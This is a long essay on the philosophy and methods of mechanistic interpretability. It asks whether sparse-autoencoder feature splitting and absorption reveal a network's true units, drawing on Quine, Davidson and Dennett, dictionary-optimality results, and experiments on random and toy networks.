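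The number of objects is less clear. Most of Bhalla and colleagues' SAEs learned some latents for the last digit of a year and others for the decade. "Year" might be one curve that the SAEs split badly, or the network might represent decades and digits separately and combine them later. The surface for colours, which has one dimension for lightness and a circular one for hue, could also count as one object or two. Experiments can help decide. If changing the decade always disturbed the digit, that would be a reason to count "year" as one object. Similarly, the surface for means and spreads could not be rebuilt by simple addition, which is a reason not to divide it in two.

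The whole-state view must also specify how much of the model's state to include. The vector for Rex belongs to one token at one layer, but later tokens and other layers may also carry information about him. If the occupant includes all of it, then the state that is the belief that Rex is a dog is also every other belief the model has at that moment. Lewis accepts this for people, for whom the system as a whole explains behaviour. But a researcher who wants to know why the model recommended dog food rather than cat food needs to identify a smaller part of the state.

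The choice of grain returns most plainly when regions are nested. Suppose one region contains all the vectors on which the model would treat Rex as a dog, and a smaller region inside it contains those on which it would treat him as a labrador. Rex's vector is in both, as well as in a region for animals and a tiny one for sleepy labradors called Rex. Once someone has chosen which effects on later layers matter, such as recommending dog food for the dog region or naming the breed for the labrador region, those effects can show where each region's edges are. But the shape of activation space does not single out one of these regions as the one that Rex's vector is really in.

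## The view that the occupant depends on the description

If activation space doesn't single out one region as the one that Rex's vector is really in, perhaps nothing does. On this view, the question of which state is the belief that Rex is a dog is incomplete until someone specifies a dictionary, a purpose or an interpreter. Relative facts of this kind can still be objective. A train can be at rest relative to a passenger's seat and moving at 100 km/h relative to a field, and a farmer who measures its speed relative to that field as 30 km/h has made a mistake.

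The best argument for relativity supposes that researchers have complete knowledge of the network, including that Rex's vector is u + 0.5v and how every later layer would respond to any change in it. They still have to decide whether to call the network's state a dog state with some detail left over, or a labrador state. Each description fits the belief role fairly well, but each has a defect that the other lacks. The common-sense concept of belief predates activation vectors, so it may not favor either description. If the facts about the network don't favor one either, only the person describing the network can choose between them.

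### Relative to what

People who find this argument attractive can mean four different things by it:

| The occupant is relative to | What this means for Rex |
|---|---|
| dictionary size | "dog" is the occupant in the small dictionary, and "labrador" or the trio of breed latents in the large one |
| training objective | with the same number of latents, an ordinary sparsity penalty favours a "dog" latent that skips labradors, and a Matryoshka loss favours one that includes them |
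| purpose of the inquiry | "dog" is the occupant for someone predicting pet-food advice, and "labrador" for someone predicting answers about breeds |
| interpreter | two people with the same dictionary, data and purpose can choose different states, and neither is wrong |

Everyone agrees that latents vary with dictionary size and training objective, but the occupant need not vary with them, just as a patient's temperature doesn't depend on how finely the thermometer is marked. To conclude that the occupant does vary, a relativist has to add that being in someone's dictionary is part of what makes a state a belief, and that is not part of the common-sense idea of belief.

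Relativity to purpose is easier to defend, because people often have good reasons to want a coarser or finer account of the same thing. It is also a modest claim, since there may be a right answer that researchers can discover together once they agree on a purpose. Under relativity to an interpreter, the version that goes back to Quine, there is no such answer even then.

### Quine's translators

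The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes a thought experiment by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, in which a translator has only speakers' behaviour to help her understand an unknown language. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The translator writes down "rabbit" and tests her guess by asking "Gavagai?" when other rabbits, or an owl, are in view. A second translator writes down "undetached rabbit part". Wherever there is a rabbit there is also an undetached part of one, so every answer that supports the first translation also supports the second.

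She might point to the rabbit's ear and then to its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. But first she has to translate "is the same as", and her colleague can translate that phrase as "is part of the same rabbit as". Each can keep their translation of "gavagai" by adjusting their translation of another phrase.

The dictionaries for Rex raise a similar problem. The "dog" latent in the small dictionary fires on the same occasions as the trio of latents in the large one. A researcher might try to choose between them by asking whether the network is in the same state when it reads about a labrador as when it reads about a poodle. But the state is the same when counted in the small dictionary's latents and different when counted in the large one's, so the question already assumes a way of counting states.

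*Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* adds that rival translation manuals each work alone, but a mixture of two generally doesn't. Dictionaries are similar, since adding the large dictionary's "labrador" feature to the small dictionary's reconstruction of Rex makes the reconstruction worse.

Noam Chomsky objected that Quine had found nothing special about translation, since every scientific theory goes beyond its evidence and nobody concludes from this that there are no facts about trees. Quine replied that the choice of translation stays open even after someone has settled on a complete theory of nature. He held that the physical facts determine all the facts, and that the physical facts relevant to meaning are about how speakers are disposed to behave. Those dispositions are compatible with more than one translation, so he concluded that there is no fact about which translation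 is right. He didn't think this made translation impossible, because a translator has good practical reasons to prefer "rabbit", such as making conversation easier. *The intentionality of observation* (1973) reads Quine's point as covering belief and desire as well as meaning.

Someone who believes that the network has one true set of features is in Chomsky's position, and can say that researchers don't yet know which features those are. Quine's reply is weaker here, because behaviour isn't the only relevant evidence. Researchers can inspect and edit every weight and activation. If they find a later computation that responds to u and ignores v, they can rule out many descriptions that behaviour alone would allow. But that finding fits both "dog" and the trio, because all three breed latents contain u. Researchers can still describe the network as having one state common to all dogs or three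 states that share a component. This looks more like a choice of notation than a deep gap in the facts, which is how Quine's student Donald Davidson saw indeterminacy in general.

### Davidson's temperature scales

*Real Patterns* (Dennett 1991) quotes a passage in which Davidson compares rival translation manuals to temperature scales. The air can be at 32 degrees Fahrenheit and 0 degrees Celsius without contradiction, and nobody infers that temperature isn't real. Infinitely many numerical scales can record all the significant relations among temperatures. Davidson thinks that one person's sentences can likewise capture another person's thoughts in more than one way, and that nothing worrying follows.

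The obvious objection to applying this to dictionaries is that Celsius and Fahrenheit can be converted into each other without loss, by the rule F = 1.8C + 32, and only some pairs of dictionaries have such a rule. If every text describes exactly one object with one colour and one shape, then "blue square" in a dictionary of combinations carries the same information as "blue" and "square" in a dictionary of simple latents. But if a text mentions a blue square and a red circle, the combined latents show which colour goes with which shape, and the four simple ones don't.

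For Rex, the conversion works in only one direction. A researcher who sees "labrador" firing at 1.12 can work out that "dog" would fire at 1, but one who sees "dog" firing at 1 can't work out the breed. Celsius and Fahrenheit, by contrast, convert both ways. Real dictionaries differ even more, since Leask and colleagues found many latents in larger dictionaries that had no close counterpart in smaller ones.

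A relativist can restore the conversion by including each dictionary's reconstruction error. The small dictionary's u plus its error of 0.5v is the whole activation vector, and so is the large dictionary's reconstruction plus its error of zero. But this supports the relativist's opponents, because the two descriptions now agree only in the way the two scales do. The scales agree because both measure the temperature, and the descriptions agree because both record the activation vector, which doesn't depend on any dictionary. If Davidson's comparison fitted perfectly, only the occupant's name would be relative.

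Two descriptions may not be equally good even if a rule converts perfectly between them, because only one may match the form in which the network stores the information. In the Othello network, researchers can label a square by whether its piece is black or white, or by whether the piece belongs to the player whose turn it is. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one labelling into the other, but Friedman and Duede (2026) point out in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that the two lead to very different results.

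### Dennett's real patterns

Dennett calls the temperature comparison flawed for a different reason. He thinks two good interpretations of a person can give different predictions about what she will do next, whereas two temperature scales never give conflicting predictions.

Dennett's argument begins with pictures made of 900 black or white dots. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If each row consists of ten black dots, then ten white ones and so on, with a few mistakes, it is shorter to state the rule and list the mistakes. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. With nine wrong dots in the picture, the list of mistakes needs only about 70 bits. With a quarter of the dots wrong, it needs about 730, which is still shorter than the full list. With half of them wrong, it is no shorter,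 so there is no pattern. Ayonrinde and colleagues use a similar measure to pick the best dictionary, but Dennett counts a pattern as real if its description is shorter than the full list by any amount, so one set of data can contain many real patterns.

Dennett then imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next dot. Jones relies on the plain stripes and sets aside money for frequent mistakes. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he is wrong only about 5% of the time, but he has to work much harder for each bet. Brown says his pattern is more real. Jones answers that he is getting just as rich. Dennett thinks the better choice depends on how dangerous mistakes are and how much effort the bettor can put in.

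Suppose Jones and Brown bet on a language model's next 100 answers about Rex, and that 90 of them depend only on his being a dog and 10 on his breed. Jones watches the "dog" latent and gets the 90 right, plus any of the other 10 that he guesses correctly. Brown watches 200 breed latents and gets all 100. Neither is mistaken, and Jones's method is better for a quick forecast, but Brown also knows everything that Jones knows. A realist can accept all of this and say that the two accounts don't conflict because they differ only in how much detail they give.

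In Dennett's more radical case, Brown and Jones attribute different beliefs and desires to a woman called Ella, but most of their predictions agree. Where they differ, each is right some of the time, with no pattern that would help either of them improve. Brown predicts that Ella will kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. If she does, Jones can attribute his error to noise, as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. Dennett concludes that the patterns they describe may be equally real, with no deeper fact to establish which of them gives Ella's actual beliefs.

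Someone could object that a close look at Ella in her last moments would favour Brown. Dennett agrees, but says that looking this closely means moving from the level of belief and desire to the level of mechanism, where prediction takes far more work. This reply is somewhat weaker for a language model, since researchers already work at the level of mechanism when they train a dictionary.

Two dictionaries would be like Ella's interpreters if each predicted the model better on some texts and nobody could combine their strengths. Leask and colleagues found that the best dictionary size varied from one dataset to another, which is weak evidence for this. But a researcher can write down which size suits which dataset, and Ella's case excludes that kind of pattern in which interpreter does better. Splitting is therefore a good example of Jones and Brown's bets on the dots, but so far only a doubtful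 example of Ella's case.

Brons draws a milder lesson from the same analogy in *Patterns, Noise, and Beliefs*. He argues that a belief report describes a belief without specifying its exact content, which is always richer than the sentence, and that different sentences can describe the same belief. "Rex is a dog" and "Rex is a labrador" might then be two partial descriptions of one state of the model. If so, it would be a mistake to look for a separate occupant for each sentence, much as it would be on Lewis's picture of belief as a map.

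### Choosing a description to suit a purpose

Leask and colleagues conclude from their experiments that researchers should either look for canonical units by some other method or choose the dictionary size that suits their task. Someone who believes in a true set of features can follow this practical advice without giving up that belief.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, go further and question the assumption that a network has a single correct set of parts, which they call the "One True Decomposition". They think this assumption is largely why researchers regard feature splitting as a problem. Other sciences manage without it. A biologist can treat a neuron's firing as one simple step in a larger mechanism, or explain the firing by another mechanism made of ion channels that open and close, and neither level is the only real one.

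Williams and colleagues recommend *explanatory pluralism*, the view that understanding a system often requires several models that serve different aims and may divide it into parts differently. One decomposition of a network might be best for controlling its outputs and another for detecting deception. Researchers should judge each by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

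The biological example supports only a limited form of relativity. Neurons and ion channels both exist whatever a biologist is studying, and her purpose affects only which she mentions. If "dog" and "labrador" are related in the same way, the network has both, and a researcher's purpose affects only which one he reports. The case for relativity would be stronger if two decompositions cut across each other, so that neither contained the parts of the other. The latents for colours and for coloured shapes come closer to that.

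Williams and colleagues also separate two meanings of "feature" that the relativist can easily confuse. The *vehicle* is the internal state that does the representing, such as a direction in activation space. The *content* is what it represents, such as being a dog. A researcher's interests can decide which content she asks about, such as dogs or labradors. The relativist needs a further argument to show that her interests also decide which vehicle carries that content.

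Friedman and Duede would move attention away from vehicles altogether. They criticise a method close to Lewis's, in which researchers list the typical features of belief, look for an internal representation that has them, and call it a belief. Their main example is the difference between believing a claim and accepting it. Someone who accepts a claim treats it as good enough to act on, perhaps without believing it. Acceptance varies with what is at stake, whereas belief responds to evidence and stays much the same across contexts. Friedman and Duede doubt that a classifier trained on activations can tell the two apart.

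For Rex, a researcher could have a user ask the model for a treat he might like in one conversation, and say in another that a vet will choose a drug based on the model's answer. If the model stops relying on Rex being a dog when the stakes rise, even though the text gives the same evidence, it had only accepted that he is one. The "dog" latent might fire in both conversations.

Friedman and Duede therefore want research to begin with behaviour across many kinds of conversation. Researchers would vary the model's training, instructions, prompts and available tools, and how much of the earlier conversation it can see, and would use mechanistic methods alongside these tests. Friedman and Duede cite the example of fish that sense their surroundings with weak electric fields. Biologists discovered how these fish filter signals only after watching them catch prey, which showed the biologists which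 signals to apply.

The proposal broadly sets aside whether language models have mental states, so it isn't a theory of belief. Behavioural tests of this kind could show whether a model treats Rex as a dog steadily enough to count as believing it. They couldn't establish whether the belief is the "dog" latent or the trio, because both go with the same behaviour. Quine derived his indeterminacy from behavioural evidence, so anyone who relied on that evidence alone would have more rival descriptions to choose from.

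### Counting the explanations of a small network

All these arguments assume that several good descriptions of one network exist. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked this on networks small enough to list the candidate explanations. Their main example had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1. An explanation had to state which logic gates the network uses to compute XOR and which neurons carry them out.

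They searched in two ways. In one, they ran every possible sub-network with all other neurons and connections removed. Of these, 85 computed XOR perfectly. For each, they looked for ways to read every neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that were consistent with its activations and with the readings of the neurons that feed into it. Each sub-network had about 536 such readings on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

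In the other search, they started from a formula for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that could stand for its intermediate steps. To test each placement of the steps, they replaced those neurons' activations with the ones from a different input and checked whether the output changed as the formula predicted. They tried only two of the 56 formulas they had listed and found 159 placements that passed every time, including some for each formula.

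Méloux and colleagues report that most of these explanations are incompatible, meaning that they propose different algorithms for the same behaviour or put the same algorithm in different places. When they increased the width of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with sub-networks, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with formulas. No network had exactly one explanation in the first search, and fewer than 2% had exactly one in the second. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates.

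An invented network shows how one neuron can have two readings. Its output is half of neuron 1, plus half of neuron 2, minus one and a half times neuron 3:

| Inputs | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both are 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| one is 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| both are 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Neuron 1 takes the values 0, 1 and 2, but a logic gate has only two values. A researcher who draws the line between 0 and 1 reads the neuron as OR, and one who draws it between 1 and 2 reads it as AND. Both readings are consistent with the output. Now suppose exactly one input is 1, so neuron 1 has the value 1, and an experimenter intervenes on it. Setting it to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0.5, which the AND reading can't explain because it treats 0 and 1 as the same value. Setting it to 2 raises the output to 1.5, which the OR reading can't explain because it treats 1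 and 2 as the same. Both effects are explained if neuron 1 is described as counting the inputs that are 1.

Some of the thousands of explanations may arise from the requirement that every neuron stand for something with only two values. Others may not conflict. If a network computes the same step in two places, explanations that each mention a different one can both be true, although Méloux and colleagues would count them as incompatible. The experiment shows that the usual tests don't select a single explanation, but it is weaker evidence that nothing could.

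The evidence also comes from toy networks. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid sub-networks in its last few layers alone. But they couldn't search the earlier layers, and nobody could run this kind of search on a language model.

They suggest that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation lets people predict and control the network, but that researchers should say so if this is their goal. For anyone who does want uniqueness, they recommend stricter tests, such as requiring an explanation to account for every part of the network, including the parts it leaves out. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't solve the problem in their experiments. They leave open whether uniqueness is achievable, and mention that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but predict the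 same results.

### Whether any attribution would be correct

Even if several descriptions can be right, Dennett argues that not all of them are, because bad interpretations fail in practice. Someone who insists that Ella didn't believe the gun was loaded may have to add that she took the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil, and then invent another fantasy to explain that one. Astrologers also claim to see patterns, but Dennett remarks that people have got rich only by selling those patterns, never by betting on them. An interpreter who said that the model takes Rex for a cat would be wrong the first time she predicted what food it recommends.

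This excludes careless attributions, but someone can still build a description to fit the data. Any set of data can be divided into pattern and noise in endlessly many ways, and a dictionary with one latent for every activation vector could reconstruct the vectors it was built from perfectly. Dennett considers a similar trick, giving each picture of 900 dots its own name and sending only the name. This doesn't shorten the message, because naming every possible picture requires names 900 bits long. A dictionary with one latent per vector fails for much the same reason once the sender has to transmit the dictionary too.

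*Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes a stricter test, under which a system contains a pattern in the full sense only if a short computer program can translate the system's states into the pattern. A program for "dog" needs one direction and a threshold, one for the trio needs three directions, and one that lists every sentence about a dog would be enormous. The test therefore rules out the list but not "dog" or the trio, though it slightly favours "dog".

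### Whether causes depend on descriptions

An objection that is harder to answer is that beliefs are supposed to be causes. Removing u from the activation vector changes the model's answers, whichever dictionary the experimenter has trained. If the belief is whatever causes the answers, and causes don't vary with the describer, it is hard to see how the belief could vary with the describer.

Dennett denies that his view deprives beliefs of causal power. He says that anyone who finds a predictive pattern of this sort has found a difference that affects what happens later, and can test it by changing one thing at a time. His example is a restaurant that puts a "Free Lunch" sign in its window. The sign draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and changing its meaning affects the crowd more than changing its colour or lettering. Beliefs are therefore the right level at which to explain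 the crowd, even though light and nerve cells are also involved.

The same test applies to the Rex example. If a researcher changes "labrador" to "poodle" in the text, the model still recommends dog food, but if she changes it to "Siamese cat", the recommendation changes. So the recommendation depends on Rex being a dog, and an answer about his breed depends on his being a labrador. Both statements are true even for people who have never seen either dictionary.

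The reply therefore preserves the causal power of beliefs by giving up much of the relativity. A researcher's purpose still decides which effect she asks about, but two interpreters who ask about the same effect can no longer disagree about which grain makes the difference to it. They can still disagree about whether to call the cause "dog" or "labrador, poodle or another dog", because no change to the text or the vector would distinguish the two descriptions.

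## Whether splitting comes from the network or from the method

Bricken and colleagues took feature splitting as a hint that a network's true features are very fine-grained, while a relativist can take it as a hint that no set of features is the true one. Both assume that a dictionary splits "dog" because of something in the network. If SAE training rewards splitting regardless of what the network does with the concept, the split supports neither view.

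### What the penalty charges for two latents

In a variant of the earlier example, u is still the direction for dogs and v the direction for labradors, but a labrador's vector is u + v instead of u + 0.5v, and any other dog's is u. An SAE has two latents for these tokens. If they point along u and v, both fire at strength 1 on a labrador, so the L1 penalty is 2.

The second latent could instead point along u + v and rebuild the labrador's vector alone. Because u + v has length √2 and the latent's direction must have length 1, the latent fires at about 1.41. The "dog" latent is then not needed for labradors and stops firing on them, which is absorption. Both dictionaries rebuild every vector perfectly with the same number of latents, so only the penalty distinguishes them, and for a labrador it is about 1.41 with absorption instead of 2 without.

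Training can get there in small steps. Let the "dog" latent give up a share δ of its strength on labradors, and let the "labrador" latent's direction tilt towards u to make up for it. The two strengths then add up to

1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)

which is 2 at the start, 1.62 when δ is a half and 1.41 when δ is 1. Every step lowers the penalty. Shi and colleagues present a version of this argument from Chanin and colleagues, in which directions can have any length and the sum falls from 2 to 1. They caution that it covers only one family of dictionaries, so it doesn't prove that the best possible dictionary absorbs.

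The calculation does not depend on the network's later layers. Even if they all used u and none used v, SAE training would still favor the dictionary in which no latent fires on every dog. The lack of such a latent is therefore no evidence that the network lacks the broad concept.

### A condition that every optimal dictionary meets

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, asks what must be true of any dictionary that training can't improve by a small change. The objective is to minimise the average, over all activation vectors x, of

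‖x − (Df + b)‖² + 2λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

where every strength f is zero or more and every direction in D has length 1. This is the familiar reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty, with a 2 added for convenience. An SAE has to compute the strengths with its encoder, but Dorrell lets them take whatever values make the loss smallest. The theory therefore describes an ideal that real SAEs only approximate.

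One kind of small change subtracts a little of one latent's activity from another's and adjusts the directions to compensate. The step with δ above does this by subtracting some of the "labrador" activity from "dog", which is possible because "dog" is active whenever "labrador" is. If "labrador" were sometimes active without "dog", the subtraction would make "dog" negative on those tokens, which the objective does not allow. Preventing this would require raising "dog" by a constant on every token, and all of that added activity would increase the penalty.

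From changes of this kind, Dorrell derives a condition that any two latents A and B must satisfy. If there are tokens on which both are silent, it says that

(highest strength of B while A is silent) ≥ (1 − cos θ) × (average strength of B over all tokens)

where cos θ is the cosine similarity of their directions. A more general form covers many latents at once.

Suppose 10% of tokens are about dogs and 2% are about labradors. Let A be "dog" and B be "labrador", with directions u and v. The average strength of "labrador" is 0.02 and the cosine similarity is 0, so the right-hand side is 0.02. The left-hand side is 0, because "labrador" never fires unless "dog" does. The pair therefore breaks the condition, and changing the angle between the directions doesn't fix this unless they become identical. A latent that fires only when a broader one fires can't be part of an optimal dictionary. "Dog"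 and "French text" don't have this problem, since each can fire at full strength without the other.

Absorption makes the pair satisfy the condition, because "labrador" now fires at 1.41 while "dog" is silent, and the right-hand side is only about 0.008. Splitting "dog" into "labrador", "poodle" and "other dogs" also satisfies it, because at most one of the three fires at a time, so each reaches its full strength while the others are silent. Dorrell treats absorption as a kind of splitting in which the latent still labelled "dog" has come to mean "dog of no listed breed".

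A small dictionary can also introduce distortion, so its broad latent may be close to the network's direction for dogs without matching it. Dorrell shows that if the dictionary has room for "dog" but not for "labrador", an optimal "dog" latent must include some of the labrador direction, even when the two directions are at right angles. In the example, if a fifth of the dog tokens are about labradors, the single direction with the smallest error leans about 13 degrees from the dog direction u towards the labrador direction v (ignoring the penalty and the constant b).

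### Where splitting would end

Leo Gao remarked that a wide enough dictionary could have one latent for each data point. Dorrell, building on earlier mathematical work, shows that such a dictionary is also optimal. If a token activates two latents with different directions, a third latent pointing along the token's vector can rebuild it with a smaller total strength, just as one latent along u + v needs less total strength than separate latents along u and v. With enough latents, every token can have its own latent.

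Some tokens can share a latent. Dorrell draws a ray from the constant b through each token's activation vector. Vectors on the same ray differ only in their distance from b, so one latent can rebuild them all by firing at different strengths. Vectors within a distance λ of b need no latent. The smallest dictionary with the lowest possible loss therefore has one latent for each ray that contains any of the remaining vectors. When Dorrell gave a dictionary 30 latents for points arranged in a cross, only four ever fired, one for each arm.

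Activation vectors from real text are unlikely to fall on a small number of rays. The vectors for a sleeping labrador and a barking one would lie on different rays, as would those for the same labrador in two different sentences. Adding another million tokens to the sample could add nearly a million rays. The finest dictionary would then reflect the sample of text as much as the network, so the fineness of a latent is no special reason to treat it as the network's own unit.

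The objective can favour many latents even when the data contain only two groups. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues on data from two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower loss than the best two-latent dictionary over a wide range of penalties. Makelov and colleagues also found that an SAE on GPT-2 Small spread a property with two values, the order of two names in a sentence, over at least ten latents. Most fired on separate small groups of sentences with no obvious shared meaning. Shi and colleagues found no study that established distinct causal roles for these latents.

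### Testing the condition on GPT-2

Dorrell tested the pair condition on a public SAE with 24,576 latents for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, using about 65,000 tokens from the web-text dataset used to train the SAE. About 3,700 latents fired on more than 0.5% of the tokens, and none of their roughly 14 million ordered pairs violated the condition. Lowering the threshold to 0.2% increased the number of pairs to 77 million, again with no violations.

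The picture changed when Dorrell applied the same SAE to data it hadn't learned from. On activation vectors from other layers, the numbers of violations were:

| Layer | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 (training layer) | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that break the condition | 146 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

At layer 8, German and French Wikipedia and computer code produced violations, but English Wikipedia did not. One of the latents involved responds to foreign words in English text, such as "résumé". On French Wikipedia it fires so widely that a latent for words like "as" and "like" never fires without it. In code, a latent for stray spaces fires on indentation, and a latent that responds to islands and beaches in English text fires only inside that indentation. Islands and indentation are unrelated, so the condition evidently depends on which latents fire together in a sample, not on what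 their labels mean.

These results fit the theory but only weakly confirm it. A pair can pass because the narrower latent fires without the broader one on a single token, and real activations are noisy enough for that to happen. Violations were also rare where they occurred. If Dorrell tested a similar number of pairs at layer 4, only about one in 100,000 failed. A latent for a dog breed would probably fire too rarely to be included in the test.

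Dorrell acknowledges that the theory has limits. The conditions are necessary for an optimum but not sufficient, so a dictionary can meet them and still be far from optimal. They apply to the idealised problem rather than to any particular encoder, and Dorrell tested only pairs and some larger sets. Many newer SAEs limit the number of active latents instead of using an L1 penalty. These designs create the same pressure, since one active latent uses less of the limit than two, but the proof doesn't cover them.

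### Dictionaries for networks that have learned nothing

The theory shows that the method can produce a split without any contribution from the network's later layers. Another check is to change the network and see whether the SAE's results change. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. In most copies, the random weights had the same average size and spread as the trained ones, but these copies had never learned anything about concepts such as dogs.

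To score the latents, another language model wrote an explanation of each one from texts on which it fired, then used the explanation to judge whether the latent fired on marked tokens in other texts. The scores for trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model, but in the smallest models the random networks scored noticeably lower. When Heap and colleagues ran trained networks on meaningless input, giving each token a fresh random vector every time it appeared, the scores fell almost to chance.

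Random networks may do well because text is already sparse, in that any one word is absent from most sentences. When a layer multiplies a sum of a few directions, f₁d₁ + f₂d₂, by a random matrix W, the result is f₁(Wd₁) + f₂(Wd₂). The layer changes the directions but keeps the strengths f₁ and f₂, so an SAE can still find the new directions. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks make their inputs sparser, but did not determine which explanation matters more.

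In the trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in the random networks they stayed tied to one or a few. The scores did not reflect this difference. A random network keeps the word "labrador" distinct from other words, so an SAE could find an excellent "labrador" latent in a network with no concept of a labrador. A latent that fires on "labrador", "poodle" and "beagle" would be harder to find, because the words' random starting vectors are unrelated. By this test, a broad latent is better evidence than a narrow one that a network has learned a concept.

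Heap and colleagues conclude only that high average scores don't prove that SAEs find something meaningful in trained networks. They don't claim that SAEs fail to do so. They varied the dictionary size in one model to check that their results held, but they didn't study splitting directly or follow individual latents from one size to the next. If "labrador" and "poodle" latents replaced a broader latent just as readily in a random network, learning couldn't have caused the split.

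### Dictionaries whose directions are nearly random

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and restricted the SAE instead. Each latent started with a random direction, and training could move it only as far as a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point. They compared these dictionaries with fully trained ones on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B:

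| Measure | Fully trained | Nearly random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of predicting from a latent's label when it fires | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Accuracy of the best single latent at detecting a concept | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Score for editing one fact and leaving others intact | 0.72 | 0.73 |

In the editing test, researchers take the latents for a word such as "Paris" and replace some of them with those for "Tokyo". The model should then output Japan as the country Paris is in, but still output French as the language spoken there. Success does not necessarily show that the latents match separate causes in the network, because the test learns which latents to swap and can swap many at once. A group of latents can encode the fact about the country even if no single latent does. At the other two sites the researchers tried, the test barely distinguished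 between dictionaries, which all scored close to 0.5.

The restricted latents may have learned real features along with a large random component, so calling them "nearly random" could be misleading. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to another direction at right angles to that starting point. This leaves a lot of room for learning, since two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a limit of 0.95, which leaves much less room. The variance explained fell to 0.69, but the detection score was still 0.64 and the editing score 0.68. When the directions couldn't move at all, the detection score was 0.69 and the editing score about 0.55, though the encoder could still learn when each latent should fire.

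Korznikov and colleagues also tested ordinary SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features, of which about 20 were active at a time. The SAEs had as many latents as the data had features, and the same number active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, the SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43%.

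The researchers present all this as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves. Latents with largely random directions can get clear labels, help to rebuild the activations and support successful edits nearly as well as ordinary latents can. In the dispute about grain, success on these three counts therefore doesn't show that "labrador" is a feature of the network, or that "dog" is.

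### When the network's units are of a different kind

The examples so far have assumed that the network has directions for "dog" and "labrador", and that the question is which one the SAE learns. Shi and colleagues use the term ontology mismatch for a deeper problem, in which the network's units aren't single directions. The curves that Bhalla and colleagues studied may be units of this kind.

Days of the week are the best-studied candidate. Shi and colleagues report experiments by Engels and colleagues on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, which represent the days as points around a circle. Replacing only the two-dimensional part of the activations that contains the circle had most of the effect of replacing the whole layer.

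Finding a circle doesn't by itself show that the network uses it as a unit. GPT-2 Small has clear circles for days but answered only 8 of 49 questions about days correctly. A circle could also be a by-product of the network storing twelve ordinary features, one for each month, in too few dimensions, because neighbouring months tend to occur in similar texts.

The mismatch can also mislead critics of SAEs. Shi and colleagues point out that a network may merge features that usually occur together. A latent that combines them would then describe the network correctly, but it would look like a mistake to anyone who expected two latents. By the same reasoning, a network could have a feature for each dog breed and none for dogs in general. A dictionary that splits "dog" would then be correct, even though the penalty would have produced the split anyway.

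### Telling the two kinds of split apart

An SAE trained only to rebuild activations can't settle the matter, because two networks can have identical activations at one layer and use them differently afterwards. In an invented example, h is the activation vector, and p is a direction for poodles at right angles to u and v. Both networks compute a score for recommending dog food:

- Network 1: u·h
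- Network 2: ReLU(u·h + v·h − 1) + ReLU(u·h + p·h − 1)

Network 1 uses the general direction for dogs. Network 2 has one route for labradors and another for poodles. Both give a score of 1 to a labrador and to a poodle, and an SAE trained on h would find the same latents in both. Editing the vector for a labrador, u + v, can distinguish them:

| Edit | Score in network 1 | Score in network 2 |
|---|---|---|
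| None | 1 | 1 |
| Remove u | 0 | 0 |
| Replace v with p | 1 | 1 |
| Remove v | 1 | 0 |

Removing the breed from the vector while leaving the general dog part tests whether the split comes from the network or the autoencoder. If the recommendation survives, the network can use the broad concept on its own, and the autoencoder made the split. If it disappears, the network needs dog and breed together. Removing the general part can't distinguish these cases because the recommendation disappears in both, and changing the breed can't distinguish them either.

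A third route in the network, for dogs of other breeds, would complicate this because it could take over once v was removed and keep the score at 1. Researchers would then have to look at the later layers and disable whatever carries the recommendation for labradors. The breeds share a route if poodles lose the recommendation too, but if only labradors lose it, the network treats the breeds separately even though the outputs are the same.

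Researchers should also estimate u and v without using the dictionary under test, for instance by comparing average activations on texts about dogs with those on similar texts about cats. They could leave some breeds out when they estimate u, then check that u has the same effects on those breeds. An edit can produce a vector that no ordinary text would, so it would help to compare the result with sentences that mention a dog but no breed.

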